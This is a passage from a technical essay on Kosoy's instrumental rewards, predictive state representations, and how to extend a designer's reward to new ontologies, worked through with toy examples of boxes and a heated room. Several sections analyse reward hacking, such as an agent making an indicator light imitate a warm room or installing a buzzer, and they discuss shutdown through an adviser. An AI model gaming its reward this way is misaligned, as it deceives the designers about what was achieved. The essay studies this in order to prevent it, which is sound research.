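The formula for the room also describes an experiment the agent could run. The agent waits once, looks at the light and stops, scoring 1.125 if the light is on and −0.125 if it is off. In a warm room the average score is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and in a cold one it is 0. The scores fall slightly outside the range 0 to 1 to compensate for the unreliable light.

Kosoy proves that all instrumental rewards have this form. She defines an experiment as a policy that can choose to stop as well as act, and that stops sooner or later with probability 1 in every possible environment. A bounded function r then gives a score to the history at that point. Her Theorem 1 has two parts:

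1. The average score of any such experiment, as a function of the instrumental state at its start, is continuous and affine.
2. For every continuous affine reward with values between 0 and 1, there is an experiment with scores between −2 and 2 whose average score equals that reward.

In the first part, the average score is affine because the probabilities of histories mix in the same proportions as the environments. To prove continuity, Kosoy shows that an experiment which always ends must have a deadline common to all environments, for example a number of steps within which it ends with probability 99% in every environment. Otherwise one could list environments in which it took ever longer. Since the space of instrumental states is compact, some of these environments would converge to a limiting environment where the experiment might never end. The average score therefore depends almost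 entirely on a limited number of steps.

The second part requires building an experiment, and the one-step case shows the main idea. Suppose the reward is 2/3 of the probability that the light comes on after heating plus 1/3 of the probability that it comes on after waiting. The agent cannot try both actions from the same state, but it can heat with probability 2/3, wait with probability 1/3, and score 1 if the light comes on. Its average score then equals the reward. In general, the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to how much the reward could vary with the response to that action. For several steps, Kosoy repeats the construction after each observation.

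Some rewards depend on infinitely many steps. Kosoy writes such a reward as a rough approximation that depends on only the next few steps, plus a series of corrections that depend on steps further ahead. The agent picks one of these terms at random, with probability proportional to its size, then measures that term alone and scales up the score. Measuring any one term takes finitely many steps, so the experiment always ends. She can make the sizes add up to less than 2, which explains the range of the scores.

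An experiment that always ends may still have an infinite average length. According to Kosoy, the average is finite if the influence of later steps on the reward shrinks at least geometrically, as it does in a discounted sum.

### Measuring a reward and earning it

The experiment defines the reward, but the agent does not have to perform it to earn the reward. Kosoy illustrates this with an imaginary agent that wants paperclips and has a closed box with levers. The levers control machinery that can bend the scrap metal inside, where mice also cause damage. The sounds from the box give only hints of what is happening. The agent can open a shutter to look through a window, but it cannot steer the machinery while the shutter is open. Opening the shutter also makes the machinery move chaotically, which ruins whatever the agent has made.

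An agent that wants paperclips to exist should open the shutter occasionally to learn which levers work and otherwise keep it closed. The reward at any moment is what the agent would see on average if it opened the shutter then. An agent rewarded only when it looked would open the shutter far too often.

*Beyond Optimism* (2024) has a simpler example of the same kind. An agent walks along a row of cells toward a reward at the right end, and a button turns monitoring on or off. With monitoring on, the agent sees its reward but is penalized. The best policy is to leave monitoring off and walk to the end, where the agent still receives the reward without seeing it. But to learn this policy, the agent first has to press the button, which would be a mistake if it already knew where the reward was. In Kosoy's setting, the measurement can also take many steps and can destroy the thing it measures.

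Seeing the whole state does not always reveal the reward either. In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort solid gold and solid silver balls into bins by weight. It can see every ball, every bin and its whole body, but it does not know which metal is heavier, so it cannot tell which arrangement is right until it weighs a ball. The reward depends on both the visible arrangement and an unknown fact about how the balls behave.

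Kosoy generalizes this to "semi-instrumental" rewards R(h, μ), which depend on the history h as well as the instrumental state μ, and are continuous and affine in μ. Each history then has its own experiment and its own way of scoring the result, so an agent that forgets its history may never be able to estimate the reward again. Semi-instrumental rewards can also depend on past events that left no trace, as long as the history records them. For example, they can distinguish a kept promise from a broken one when neither left a trace, which an instrumental reward cannot do because an instrumental state describes only the future.

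A drawback of the wider class is that every policy has a semi-instrumental reward that makes it optimal under every prior, for instance one that gives 1 as long as every action so far has followed the policy. If such rewards count as goals, even the most foolish behavior is a perfect pursuit of some goal. Kosoy therefore considers instrumental rewards the better model of goal-directed behavior, because they depend only on the state of the environment.

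### Predictive state representations

Before Kosoy's essay, *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) proposed describing a state by the results of experiments instead of using hidden states, which are hard to learn because they aren't directly tied to the data. The basic unit is a test, a sequence of actions and observations such as "heat, on, wait, off". Its prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation (PSR) is a list of tests whose predictions are enough to calculate the predictions of all other tests.

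One of their examples has five positions in a row. The "float" action moves the system one position left or right at random, and the "reset" action sends it to the right end. The observation is 1 if the agent resets when the system is already there, and 0 otherwise. The chance that another reset gives 1 is 1 immediately after a reset, 0.5 after one or two floats, and 0.375 after three or four, and it falls toward 0.2 with more floats. A PSR can reproduce these probabilities, but no model that uses only a fixed number of recent steps can. Littman and colleagues prove that a linear PSR, in which every prediction is a weighted sum of the predictions for the listed tests, never needs more tests than the number of states in the smallest POMDP for the same system.

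An instrumental state is the complete collection of such predictions, and a PSR is a selection that suffices for one environment. A PSR is more practical to learn, but the selection differs between environments, and a reward for all ontologies needs a common domain. Instrumental states provide that domain, which includes every environment with the given actions and observations, even those that are not finite POMDPs. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) shows formally that PSRs are more general than models with hidden states.

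Littman and colleagues left rewards out because they wanted only to predict. Baisero and Amato add them in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*. For each test, they list its probability from each hidden state. A linear PSR can reproduce a POMDP's rewards exactly if and only if the rewards are a weighted sum of these lists. An instrumental reward that agrees with the POMDP on every state exists under the same condition, because a weighted sum of test probabilities is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state. To prove that exact agreement can be impossible, they use a POMDP with only one possible observation, much like Kosoy's example. Every test then has probability 1, so no function of the predictions can match a reward that changes.

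Among 63 standard problems, 8 did not meet the condition. In one of them, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, picking up a load at one end and dropping it at the other. It earns a reward for each pickup and each delivery, but it observes only whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between. Carrying a load does not affect its observations. The PSR therefore merges the "loaded" and "unloaded" states of each cell, and its closest approximation gives a reward of 0.5 at either end, whether or not the agent is loaded. The best plan under this approximation is to walk to one end and stay there. In simulations, this policy earned an average return of 0.6 in the real task, compared with 4.5 for the optimal policy and 1.2 for random actions.

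So some of the rewards that the condition excludes are less strange than a reward for undetectable states. People would consider carrying a load back and forth an ordinary task. A semi-instrumental reward can express this task, because once the agent has visited either end, its history shows whether it has a load. An instrumental reward can express it only if the designer changes the observations, for example by adding a load sensor.

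Baisero and Amato propose reward-predictive state representations, which predict future rewards alongside future observations even though the agent never sees the rewards. These can represent the rewards of any finite POMDP, and they led to the same returns as the original POMDP in all six problems the researchers could solve. But two states that no experiment can distinguish may have different rewards, a problem that Kosoy's definition removes. The predicted rewards also come from one particular POMDP, so they don't define rewards for the states of a new ontology.

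### How well an agent can learn

Restricting the rewards is worthwhile only if agents can then learn to earn them. Kosoy's Theorem 2 shows that they can in a limited setting. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the current one. The agent does not know the transition rule but starts with a prior over a set of possible rules. The reward is semi-instrumental and depends on the visible state and the instrumental state, as in the example of the robot with the balls. The agent can estimate the reward by running an experiment that takes at most t steps on average.

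The theorem excludes traps as well. The quantity τ measures how much total reward an optimal agent can lose by starting in the worst state instead of the best one, and it must stay finite as the agent becomes more patient. The theorem then guarantees a policy whose regret per step, averaged over the prior, is at most about

C × [(τ + t)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))]^(1/3)

when the discount factor γ is close to 1. C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. D₁ and D₂ measure how complicated the set of possible reward functions is. D₁ (the Minkowski–Bouligand dimension) describes how fast the number of functions needed to approximate the whole set grows as the approximation gets finer. D₂ is, roughly, the length of the longest sequence of states in which each reward can still be surprising after one has learned the earlier ones.

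The expression goes to zero as γ approaches 1, so a patient agent loses almost nothing per step, whereas in Kosoy's unlearnable example the average loss stays near 1/2. The robot with the balls has only two possible reward functions, one for "gold is heavier" and one for "silver is heavier". Kosoy's earlier essay, *Dimensional regret without resets*, implies that D₁ is then 0 and D₂ is at most 1, however many balls there are.

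The same essay has a bound for agents that know their reward function, in which the square root of (1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)) replaces the cube root. The guarantee for hidden rewards therefore improves more slowly as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.999, the square root is about 0.08 and the cube root is about 0.19. At γ = 0.999999, they are about 0.004 and 0.024.

The difference comes from the time the agent spends on measurement. Kosoy adapts posterior sampling, an algorithm from *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*. The agent draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs, acts for an episode as though it were true, and then draws another. In Kosoy's version, the agent also runs the reward experiment between episodes. If an episode lasts T steps on average, the experiments cause a loss of about (τ + t)/T per step. Longer episodes reduce this loss, but the agent then runs fewer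 experiments and knows less about its reward. This causes a second loss, which grows with the square root of T. Choosing T to balance the two losses gives the cube root. Episode lengths are random, so the agent has some chance of running the reward experiment after any step.

The theorem has gaps that matter for an agent whose ontology changes. It doesn't cover the general case of hidden states, which Kosoy left for a later essay. The formula also applies only in the limit of very patient agents. For less patient agents, there is another term that depends on how complicated the possible transition rules are. Kosoy warns that this term may be significant in practice because realistic models can have exponentially many states.

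### What happens after the agent's own end

An instrumental reward depends on what the agent could observe later, which is a problem if the agent may not exist later. Kosoy's formalism assumes that actions and observations continue forever. If the robot bodyguard receives the same special observation after every kind of death, all its deaths share the same instrumental state and therefore the same reward.

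This objection seems serious, because people often want a machine to achieve something that outlasts it. Theorem 2 would not cover the bodyguard in any case, since its destruction is a trap.

Kosoy considers several repairs. In one, the agent becomes a "ghost" that still observes the real world but can no longer affect it. Some priors might produce such hypotheses without anyone intending it. For an AI that watches a room through a camera, a simple hypothesis might describe a video of the room that continues after the AI has shut down. Different outcomes in the room would then be different instrumental states, and self-sacrifice could be worthwhile. Kosoy calls this a very fragile construct and doubts that it would guarantee reasonable behavior, since the agent's behavior would depend on how the prior happens to continue a video that nobody will see.

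Another repair is to add many "dead" states with different rewards. This means dropping the learnability requirement and requiring only that the agent act optimally according to its prior. Kosoy finds this standard too weak, because it guarantees nothing about any particular environment, and also too strong, because computing the optimal policy is intractable. She hoped to find an intermediate standard.

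She seems most hopeful about an idea from delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can leave a decision to an external adviser. The regret guarantee she hopes for would require each hypothesis to divide its states into living and dead ones. Dead states never lead back to living ones, the agent's actions have no effect in them, and their rewards can be anything. The rewards of living states must still depend only on their instrumental states, and the agent needs an experiment that it knows is safe for estimating those rewards.

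In this design, the agent learns from the adviser when to sacrifice itself, because it could not learn this by experiment. The same mechanism could help people to switch the agent off. If the adviser acts to shut the agent down, and this is the best action under some permitted reward function, the agent will assist. Kosoy argues that this would also hold for any agents it builds, since building one may be irreversible and would need the adviser's approval. She speculates that human self-sacrifice works in a similar way, with society advising individuals on the value of a world they will not see. On this account, humanity as a whole could not sacrifice itself, because it has no adviser.

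## Extending a reward from one ontology to every ontology

In the room example, many instrumental rewards give 1 to "warm" and 0 to "cold" but disagree about a room where a faulty wire keeps the light on. A designer could avoid choosing among them by writing the reward as an experiment from the start. But in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, Baisero and Amato call designing rewards from test probabilities extremely unintuitive compared with assigning them to states. In their loading and unloading task, the closest such reward is a weighted sum of five tests, and its weights (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5) don't show that this reward changes the task.

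Designers will therefore go on assigning rewards to states, and they need a procedure for extending them. Kosoy describes the task geometrically, and her description breaks down into three steps:

1. Find the instrumental state I_T(s) of every state s in the old ontology. This gives a finite set of points in the space of all instrumental states.
2. Check that the old reward respects mixtures among these points.
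3. Choose a continuous affine function on the whole space that agrees with the old reward at the points.

If the reward passes the check, it determines a unique affine function on the affine span of the points, the smallest flat region that contains them (a line for two points, a plane for three that are not on one line). The designer has to choose how to extend the function beyond the span.

### A box to press or shake

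The following example is not from the literature. An agent can press a box or shake it, and then hears either a sound or nothing. It acts only once, so an instrumental state is a pair (p, q), where p is the probability of a sound after pressing and q is the probability of a sound after shaking. The designer's ontology has two states, an empty box and a full box. The empty box never makes a sound, so it corresponds to (0, 0), and its reward is 0. The full box always makes a sound, so it corresponds to (1, 1), and its reward is 1.

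An affine function on pairs has the form a + bp + dq. The reward of the empty box requires a = 0, and the reward of the full box then requires b + d = 1. Every extension is therefore

R(p, q) = cp + (1 − c)q

for some number c.

Now the agent adopts a model with more kinds of boxes. One kind contains foam that squeaks when pressed but not when shaken. Its instrumental state is (1, 0), so its reward is c. Another kind contains marbles in a rigid case, which rattle when shaken but make no sound when pressed. Its state is (0, 1), so its reward is 1 − c. If the designer wants all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, c must also lie in that range, but the old rewards don't restrict c any further.

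The number of free parameters grows with the number of steps. An affine function has one more parameter than a state has coordinates. For the box, a state has 2, 10 or 42 coordinates over one, two or three steps. The two old states fix two of the parameters, which leaves 1, 9 or 41 free. A larger old ontology would fix more, but at most one per state, and there is no limit on the dimension of the space of instrumental states.

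### When the old reward fails the check

Suppose the old ontology also has a "half-full" state that makes a sound half the time, whatever the agent does. It is at (1/2, 1/2), halfway between empty and full, so its reward must be 1/2 for every value of c. If the designer gave it a reward of 0.3, no extension exists.

In general, if weights w_s add up to zero and satisfy Σ w_s I_T(s) = 0, the rewards must satisfy Σ w_s R(s) = 0. For a finite POMDP, a program can check this by building a matrix U with a row for each state and a column for each test in a "core set". A core set is a largest possible set of tests whose probabilities are linearly independent. If the number of columns (the rank) equals the number of states, every reward satisfies the condition. Otherwise, the number of constraints is the number of states minus the rank. The loading task has ten states and rank five, so it has five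 constraints, one for each cell.

Let R be the list of old rewards and U⁺ the pseudoinverse of U (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one). Of all the lists that satisfy the constraints, UU⁺R is the closest to R, as measured by the sum of squared errors over the states. R itself satisfies the constraints exactly when UU⁺R = R.

A designer whose reward fails could adopt the corrected list. In the box, the rewards 0, 0.3 and 1 for empty, half-full and full would become about −0.07, 0.43 and 0.93. These changes are small, but Baisero and Amato warn that small errors in the reward can lead to large errors in the policy, and their own cases involved large errors. In each of the eight standard problems that failed the check, the largest error was at least half the largest reward. In three of the six that they could solve, the best policy for the corrected reward averaged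 a return of 0.0, where the true optimum was 1.4, 3.3 and 49.2. In three of the six, random actions also scored higher on the corrected reward than the truly optimal policy did. As in the loading task, it is better to change the agent's observations or let the reward depend on its history.

If a reward passes, the same matrix also extends it to every environment, because U⁺R gives a weight to each test in the core set and those tests have probabilities in every environment. But a POMDP has many core sets, which can give different extensions. For the box, a search that starts with pressing can stop after "press, silence" and "press, sound", which gives R = p and c = 1. A search that starts with shaking gives c = 0. Baisero and Amato did not need to choose between core sets because they applied the weights only to the POMDP that the rewards came from.

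### Choosing by geometry

Kosoy suggests four ways to choose an extension, two of them geometric. One is to take the affine function whose linear part has the smallest norm, which means, roughly, the reward that changes least from one state to another. This requires a measure of the distance between instrumental states. Her essay defines one, the total variation distance:

d(x, y) = sup |r(x) − r(y)|,

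where r ranges over all affine functions with values between 0 and 1. For the box, d is the larger of the differences in p and in q. The norm of an extension is then |c| + |1 − c|, which equals 1 for every c from 0 to 1. All of these extensions tie.

Ties like this arise in general because, under this distance, the norm of a reward is the difference between its highest and lowest values. No extension can have a smaller range than the old rewards, and every extension that stays within the old range is equally good, so the rule only excludes extensions with values outside that range.

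The ordinary Euclidean norm gives a single answer. It equals √(c² + (1 − c)²), which is smallest at c = 1/2, so the foam and the marbles each get 1/2. However, this answer depends on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose the designer counts shaking the box to the left and shaking it to the right as separate actions. The full box is now at (1, 1, 1), and the smallest Euclidean norm gives each action a weight of 1/3. The foam box drops from 1/2 to 1/3, although neither the box nor the goal has changed.

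Kosoy points out that the natural norms on instrumental states do not come from an inner product, so she expects that the choice will usually not be unique. She concedes that the geometric approach may not yield much.

Her other geometric suggestion is to pick a privileged projection, a map that sends every instrumental state to a point in the affine span and leaves points already in the span fixed. A new state's reward is then the old reward at the point it is sent to. In the box, the span is the diagonal line through empty and full, and an affine projection sends (p, q) to (t, t) with t = cp + (1 − c)q. The designer still has to choose c. Projecting at a right angle to the diagonal gives c = 1/2, keeping p fixed gives c = 1, and keeping q fixed gives c = 0.

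One advantage of a projection over a norm is that the designer chooses it before writing any particular goal, and it extends every consistent reward on the old ontology in the same way. Like de Blanc's map φ, a projection expresses new states in terms of old ones. It may give some old states negative weights, which φ never does, but it always preserves mixtures.

### Choosing by simplicity

The other two suggestions rely on Occam's razor. Every instrumental reward is the average score of some experiment, so if a computer can carry out the experiment, a program can describe the reward. Kosoy asks for a single program that computes both the agent's actions and the score, so that anything they share counts only once toward the program's length. The designer can then choose the extension with the shortest program, for a fixed universal Turing machine (in effect, a fixed programming language).

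For the box, the program "press and report" scores 1 if there is a sound, so R = p and the foam box gets a reward of 1. "Shake and report" gives it 0. A program for c = 1/2 would have to press or shake at random, and would probably be longer than either. So the rule tends to make the foam box either as good as a full one or worthless, depending on whether "press" or "shake" is shorter in the chosen language.

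Kosoy's remaining suggestion softens this. It averages over all extensions, using a simplicity prior, which gives a program of L bits a weight proportional to 2^−L. The prior is conditional, meaning that it counts only the programs that agree with the old rewards. An average of such extensions still agrees with the old rewards and still respects mixtures, so it is an extension too. If only the two programs above mattered and had lengths L_press and L_shake, the foam's reward would be

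c = 1 / (1 + 2^(L_press − L_shake)).

c is 1/2 if the lengths are equal, 2/3 if "press and report" is one bit shorter, and 0.999 if it is ten bits shorter.

Any measure of simplicity based on program length depends on the programming language. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy notes that theorems usually limit this dependence. For example, changing the language alters the length of an object's shortest description by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. This constant matters little for objects with very long descriptions, but it is too large to help with the box, where a difference of one bit matters and a translator takes many bits.

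The old rewards stay the same if pressing and shaking trade places, and this symmetry limits the average somewhat. Suppose we can turn any program into its mirror image by adding a k-bit instruction that swaps the two actions. If all the extensions have rewards between 0 and 1, the average for the foam must then lie between 1/(1 + 2^k) and 2^k/(1 + 2^k). For k = 3, the bounds are 1/9 and 8/9.

The same survey proposes using simplicity to infer an agent's goal from its policy. The method is to look for a simple utility function and prior that the policy serves well, and to reject contrived ones such as "follow exactly this policy". Kosoy expects some stability under a change of language for strongly goal-directed policies, but not for arbitrary systems, since a rock, for example, has no canonical goal. (She also conjectured that a perfectly rational policy nearly determines its utility function.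 This proved false as stated, although other versions might hold.) A complicated policy contains a lot of evidence about the goal, which can outweigh the length of a translator between languages. A reward on two states contains very little, and the agent's experience adds none, because the agent learns from it about boxes and not about what the designer wanted from them.

The results for the foam box are:

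| Rule | Reward of the foam box (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| Smallest norm, total variation | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Smallest norm, Euclidean | 1/2, or 1/3 with two kinds of shaking |
| Projection | c, depending on its direction |
| Shortest description | 1 if "press and report" is shortest, 0 if "shake and report" is |
| Average over the two programs | 2/3 if "press and report" is one bit shorter |

### Noisy states and rewards outside the old range

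Real boxes are less reliable. Suppose that an empty box makes a sound 20% of the time and a full one 80% of the time, whichever action the agent takes. The old states are now at (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), still with rewards 0 and 1. The extensions become

R(p, q) = (cp + (1 − c)q − 0.2) / 0.6.

A box that never makes a sound gets −1/3, and a box that always does gets 4/3. These values are the same for every c, because both boxes lie on the line through the old states.

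The designer can bring the rewards back between 0 and 1 by replacing R with 0.6R + 0.2. The empty box then has reward 0.2, the full box has 0.8, and the agent's preferences stay the same. But those preferences may be the problem, because the agent prefers a box that always makes a sound to a full one, so it might empty the box and install a buzzer.

Cutting the rewards off at 0 and 1 would violate consistency under mixtures. The silent box would get 0 and a box at (0.4, 0.4) would keep its reward of 1/3, so a fair coin flip between them would be worth 1/6. But the coin flip is at (0.2, 0.2), so no experiment could distinguish it from an empty box, which has reward 0. The agent would value the same situation at 1/6 or at 0, depending on how the situation is described in its model.

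### Does state matching respect mixtures?

We can use the noisy box to partly test Kosoy's doubt that de Blanc's procedure respects mixtures, using only the observation part of de Blanc's criterion. For each new state, the agent looks for the mixture of old states whose predicted sounds are closest to the new state's, measured by the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences for pressing and shaking. The full procedure also matches transitions and fits a map in the other direction, either of which can change the answer.

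If the mixture is "full" with probability w, it predicts a sound with probability 0.2 + 0.6w. The reward of the new state is then simply w. Matching and affine extension give the following rewards:

| New state | Matching | Affine extension |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1/3 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 4/3 |

The matching column fails the same way the cut-off does. Halfway between (0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4), consistency requires 1/6, but matching gives 0. Since w is a probability, it cannot fall below 0 to describe a box quieter than all the old ones.

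In the original box without noise, the closest mixture has w = (p + q)/2, which is a legitimate extension with c = 1/2. Matching by observations can therefore respect mixtures, but whether it does depends on the geometry of the old states. Suppose a full box always makes a sound when the agent presses it but only half the time when the agent shakes it, while an empty box is always silent. Matching then gives 1 to the foam at (1, 0) and 1/2 to the marbles at (0, 1). A fair coin flip between them should be worth 0.75, but matching gives it 0.61. The divergence involves logarithms, and the best w here is not an affine function of p and q, even though the limits of 0 and 1 on w have no effect.

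Kosoy's suspicion was therefore right about this part of the criterion. These cases do not settle whether the transition terms would ever repair the inconsistency.

*Extension & Universality* (2015), an essay on how agents should learn concepts, also recommends a map between ontologies that minimises something like the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It says new concepts should extend old knowledge without invalidating it, just as new physics for very large or very small scales should leave classical mechanics intact at the scales in between. Matching meets this requirement in all the boxes above, since the old states keep their rewards. The inconsistencies arise only among the new states, where agreement with the old reward does not prevent them.

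### Does the simplest reward fit what the designer meant?

Occam's razor excludes many rewards that no designer would want. For example, "press and report, but reverse the score if the serial number is prime" agrees with the old reward on any boxes whose serial numbers are not prime, and its extra clause makes it longer. The choice is harder when the intended reward and a poor substitute are both short.

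In the room, the shortest experiment is probably to wait once and look at the light. This is the reward that gives a stuck light 1.125. The designer could look twice instead, and choose scores that give the stuck light 0:

| Light in two looks | Score |
|---|---|
| On both times | 0 |
| On once | 5.625 |
| Off both times | −1.25 |

A warm room still gets an average reward of 0.81 × 0 + 0.18 × 5.625 − 0.01 × 1.25 = 1, and a cold one still gets an average of 0. But a light that alternates between on and off now gets 5.625, so the repair gives a much larger reward to a different fault.

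Looking more times solves both problems. Suppose the agent waits 100 times and scores 1 if the light was on between 60 and 99 times. A warm room almost always passes, since the chance that its light is on all 100 times is about 0.003%. A cold room, a stuck light and an alternating light all fail. Adjusting the scores slightly makes the average exactly 1 for "warm" and exactly 0 for "cold". The designer would surely prefer this reward to one based on a single look, but its program is longer because it has to count and compare.

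Under the total variation distance, the smallest-norm rule instead favors longer experiments. The norm is the range of the reward, which is 1.25 for a single look, about 1.06 for a majority vote over three looks and barely more than 1 for the test with 100 looks. A longer experiment with a smaller range always exists, so no extension has the smallest norm. For infinitely many steps, Kosoy uses a modified distance that multiplies differences visible within n steps by λⁿ, for some λ between 0 and 1, and takes the largest result. In the room example, a single look attains the smallest norm when λ = 0.9. When λ = 0.95, the majority vote attains it instead, and gives the stuck light a reward of about 1.03. The designer's choice of λ therefore partly determines how easily a fault can fool the agent.

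Every extension still values some rigged room above a warm one. A warm room can produce any finite sequence of lights, so it is equivalent to a lottery over rigged rooms whose lights follow fixed rules, and every finite set of responses has some chance of occurring. The warm room's reward of 1 is the average reward over this lottery. If no rigged room had a reward above 1, nearly all of them would need a reward of exactly 1. Continuity would then give every room a reward of 1, which contradicts the cold room's reward of 0. With 100 looks, the excess reward is tiny, and the agent would have to make the light imitate a warm room convincingly. It might still do so if this cost less than heating.

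The language of the experiments also affects what counts as simple, because these programs refer to the agent's actions and observations. Kosoy writes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that scientists call a theory simple because of its equations for particles or fields, and that equations for the colors reaching a person's retina would be extremely complicated. She raises this as an objection to AIXI's prior over environments, but it applies to rewards too. For an agent that sees through a camera, "the room is warm" takes a longer program than "the top left pixel is bright", although the designer would find the warm room a much simpler idea.

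A designer can reduce the influence of any rule by adding more states to the old ontology. Giving the foam box a reward of 0 fixes c = 0 and removes the need for a rule. But the marbles then get 1, because the rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) must add up to 1. A designer who wants 0 for both has to give the agent a better experiment, such as opening the lid. When two boxes differ in a way that matters, it generally seems more useful to let the agent observe the difference than to guess at it with a rule.

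### The question restated

No published work seems to have tried Kosoy's four suggestions on a larger problem. In 2023, she still listed the lack of a simple, natural way to specify instrumental rewards as their main drawback. Her entry on the problem in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* changes the question and does not mention norms, projections or program length.

In the new version, the designer's ontology no longer has to be a complete POMDP. It can leave some probabilities unspecified, so many detailed environments may fit it. The designer defines a hidden reward on the ontology's states. A semi-instrumental reward, which may depend on the history, matches this hidden reward if it gives the same value in every environment that fits the ontology, after every history that could occur there. Kosoy asks which hidden rewards have such a match, and for which ontologies all of them do.

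This leaves the designer fewer choices, because the reward must now agree with the original in many environments, not just at a few points. In the foam box example, if the designer's ontology allowed a "full" box to respond to pressing and shaking in any way, (1, 0) would be a possible response for "full" and would need a reward of 1. But if "empty" were equally unrestricted, the same point would also need a reward of 0, and no instrumental reward could satisfy both requirements.

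## Rewards on hidden states that each new model must refine

An agent could also keep the designer's ontology permanently and fit every later model to it. Kosoy takes this approach in the "Hidden Rewards" section of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. The designer defines a reward on the states of one ontology, and every hypothesis the agent considers must include both a model and a map from that model back to those states. De Blanc's agent instead adopts a new model first and then searches for a map.

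Christiano was considering a similar agent when he objected that an agent whose prior and utility function share an ontology can never abandon that ontology. Such an agent becomes confused if its designer got the details wrong. In Kosoy's approach, the designer can leave unknown details open for later models to fill in.

### An ontology with open probabilities

A POMDP assigns an exact probability to every transition. Kosoy replaces each transition distribution with a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions, where "convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members. For example, the designer might know only that the light comes on in a warm room with probability between 0.8 and 1. The credal set contains all the distributions consistent with this, without ranking them. The true probability may also change from one step to the next within that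 range.

Credal sets are a standard tool for imprecise probabilities. Kosoy uses them in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that can't assume one of their hypotheses describes the world exactly. An incomplete hypothesis still makes some predictions, and the agent prepares for the worst case consistent with those predictions. Kosoy describes this as a game against an imaginary opponent called Murphy, who chooses whatever the hypothesis leaves open.

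A POMDP with credal sets is an infra-POMDP. It has a set of states S₀, a credal set σ₀ for the starting state, a function ω₀ that gives the observation in each state, and a credal set T₀(s, a) for the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Since the state determines the observation, the room with the indicator light now needs four states, one for each combination of warm or cold and on or off. Suppose the designer sets these rules:

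- The room may start in any state.
- Heating leaves the room warm with probability at least 0.7.
- Waiting doesn't change the temperature.
- Whatever the temperature, the light shows it correctly (on for warm, off for cold) with probability at least 0.8.

Many rooms fit, including the original, which has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. The hidden reward is 1 in the two warm states and 0 in the two cold ones.

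### The map back to the ontology

A "hidden environment" is an ordinary POMDP, with states S, starting distribution σ, observation function ω and transition rule T, together with a map λ from S to S₀. The map has to satisfy three conditions:

1. ω(s) = ω₀(λ(s)). A new state and the old state it maps to produce the same observation.
2. λ∗σ ∈ σ₀. The new starting distribution, translated into old states, is one that the ontology allows.
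3. λ∗T(s, a) ∈ T₀(λ(s), a). For every new state and action, the same holds for the distribution of the next state.

Here λ∗ translates a distribution by adding up the probabilities of all new states that map to the same old state.

Suppose the agent discovers that the heater has a filter. Heating works with probability 0.95 if the filter is clean and 0.75 if it is clogged, and the light is correct 90% of the time. The new model has eight states, and λ simply ignores the filter. Translated into old states, the results of heating are:

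| State after heating | Clean filter | Clogged filter |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, light on | 0.855 | 0.675 |
| Warm, light off | 0.095 | 0.075 |
| Cold, light on | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Cold, light off | 0.045 | 0.225 |

Both columns make the room warm with probability at least 0.7 and keep the light accurate enough, so they pass. If waiting also preserves the temperature, the model is a refinement of the ontology, and each of its eight states gets the reward of the old state it maps to, without the designer having to consider filters.

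If the agent discovers a window that lets a warm room cool while the agent waits, the same kind of map fails, because the ontology requires waiting to preserve the temperature. The designer should have left the effect of waiting on temperature unspecified as well.

A refinement can also leave details open, which makes it an infra-POMDP itself that a later model can refine further. The maps compose, so the agent can still trace every state back to the original ontology. In *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, Kosoy imagines an environment as the limit of an infinite sequence of such refinements, each making some arbitrary choice. Most such environments would have no finite description, but a learning algorithm that handles the finite stages could still do well in them.

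### What the designer gains

Hidden rewards are easy to write because the designer assigns numbers to states with familiar names and doesn't need to invent an experiment that measures them. The loading and unloading task, which no instrumental reward can express, can be written as a reward for reaching the right end of the corridor with or without a load. Kosoy also allows the reward to depend on the whole history of ontology states, so a designer could assign a reward for keeping a room warm all night.

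The reward also keeps its meaning after the agent dies. In a note on agents that are part of the world they act on, Kosoy asks what kind of agent can plan for events after its death. She counts reprogramming as death, as when someone changes an AI that values paperclips into one that values staples. Instrumental rewards don't quite suit this purpose, she writes, because they still depend on the agent's actions and observations, so she turns to rewards in a fixed ontology. A robot bodyguard with such a reward can value a future in which the person lives and the robot doesn't, even if the robot would observe nothing whether the person lived or died.

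Rewards on hidden states might also let us compare the goals of different agents. If one agent sees the light and another sees a camera picture, they could share the states "warm" and "cold" and the reward on those states, and differ only in what they observe.

These gains come with a loss of consistency, since two situations that no experiment can distinguish may now have different rewards. For example, if the ontology of de Blanc's corridor lets a location take two moves to cross, the new middle location can map to old location 2 or old location 3. Both maps satisfy all the conditions, and the choice between them depends only on the agent's prior.

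### Observations that the ontology rules out

The rules for the room imply that the light comes on after heating with probability at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If the bulb has burnt out, no refinement fits, and the agent cannot represent what has happened. Every hypothesis it can consider gives a probability below 0.03% to the light staying off after each of ten heatings.

A light that is stuck on causes a subtler error. While the agent waits, the light is on at least 80% of the time in a warm room and at most 20% of the time in a cold one. If the agent starts with even odds and sees the light on through ten waits, it must put the chance of a cold room at about one in a million or less, because the ontology doesn't include the possibility of a faulty wire.

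Kosoy objects to such restrictions on principle. The ontology expresses what the designer values, and she sees no reason why the real world should conform to it. She calls an ontology *undogmatic* if it admits every observable environment, meaning that every possible pattern of responses to the agent's actions comes from some refinement. She would like an ontology and a hidden reward that meet three conditions together:

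1. The ontology is undogmatic.
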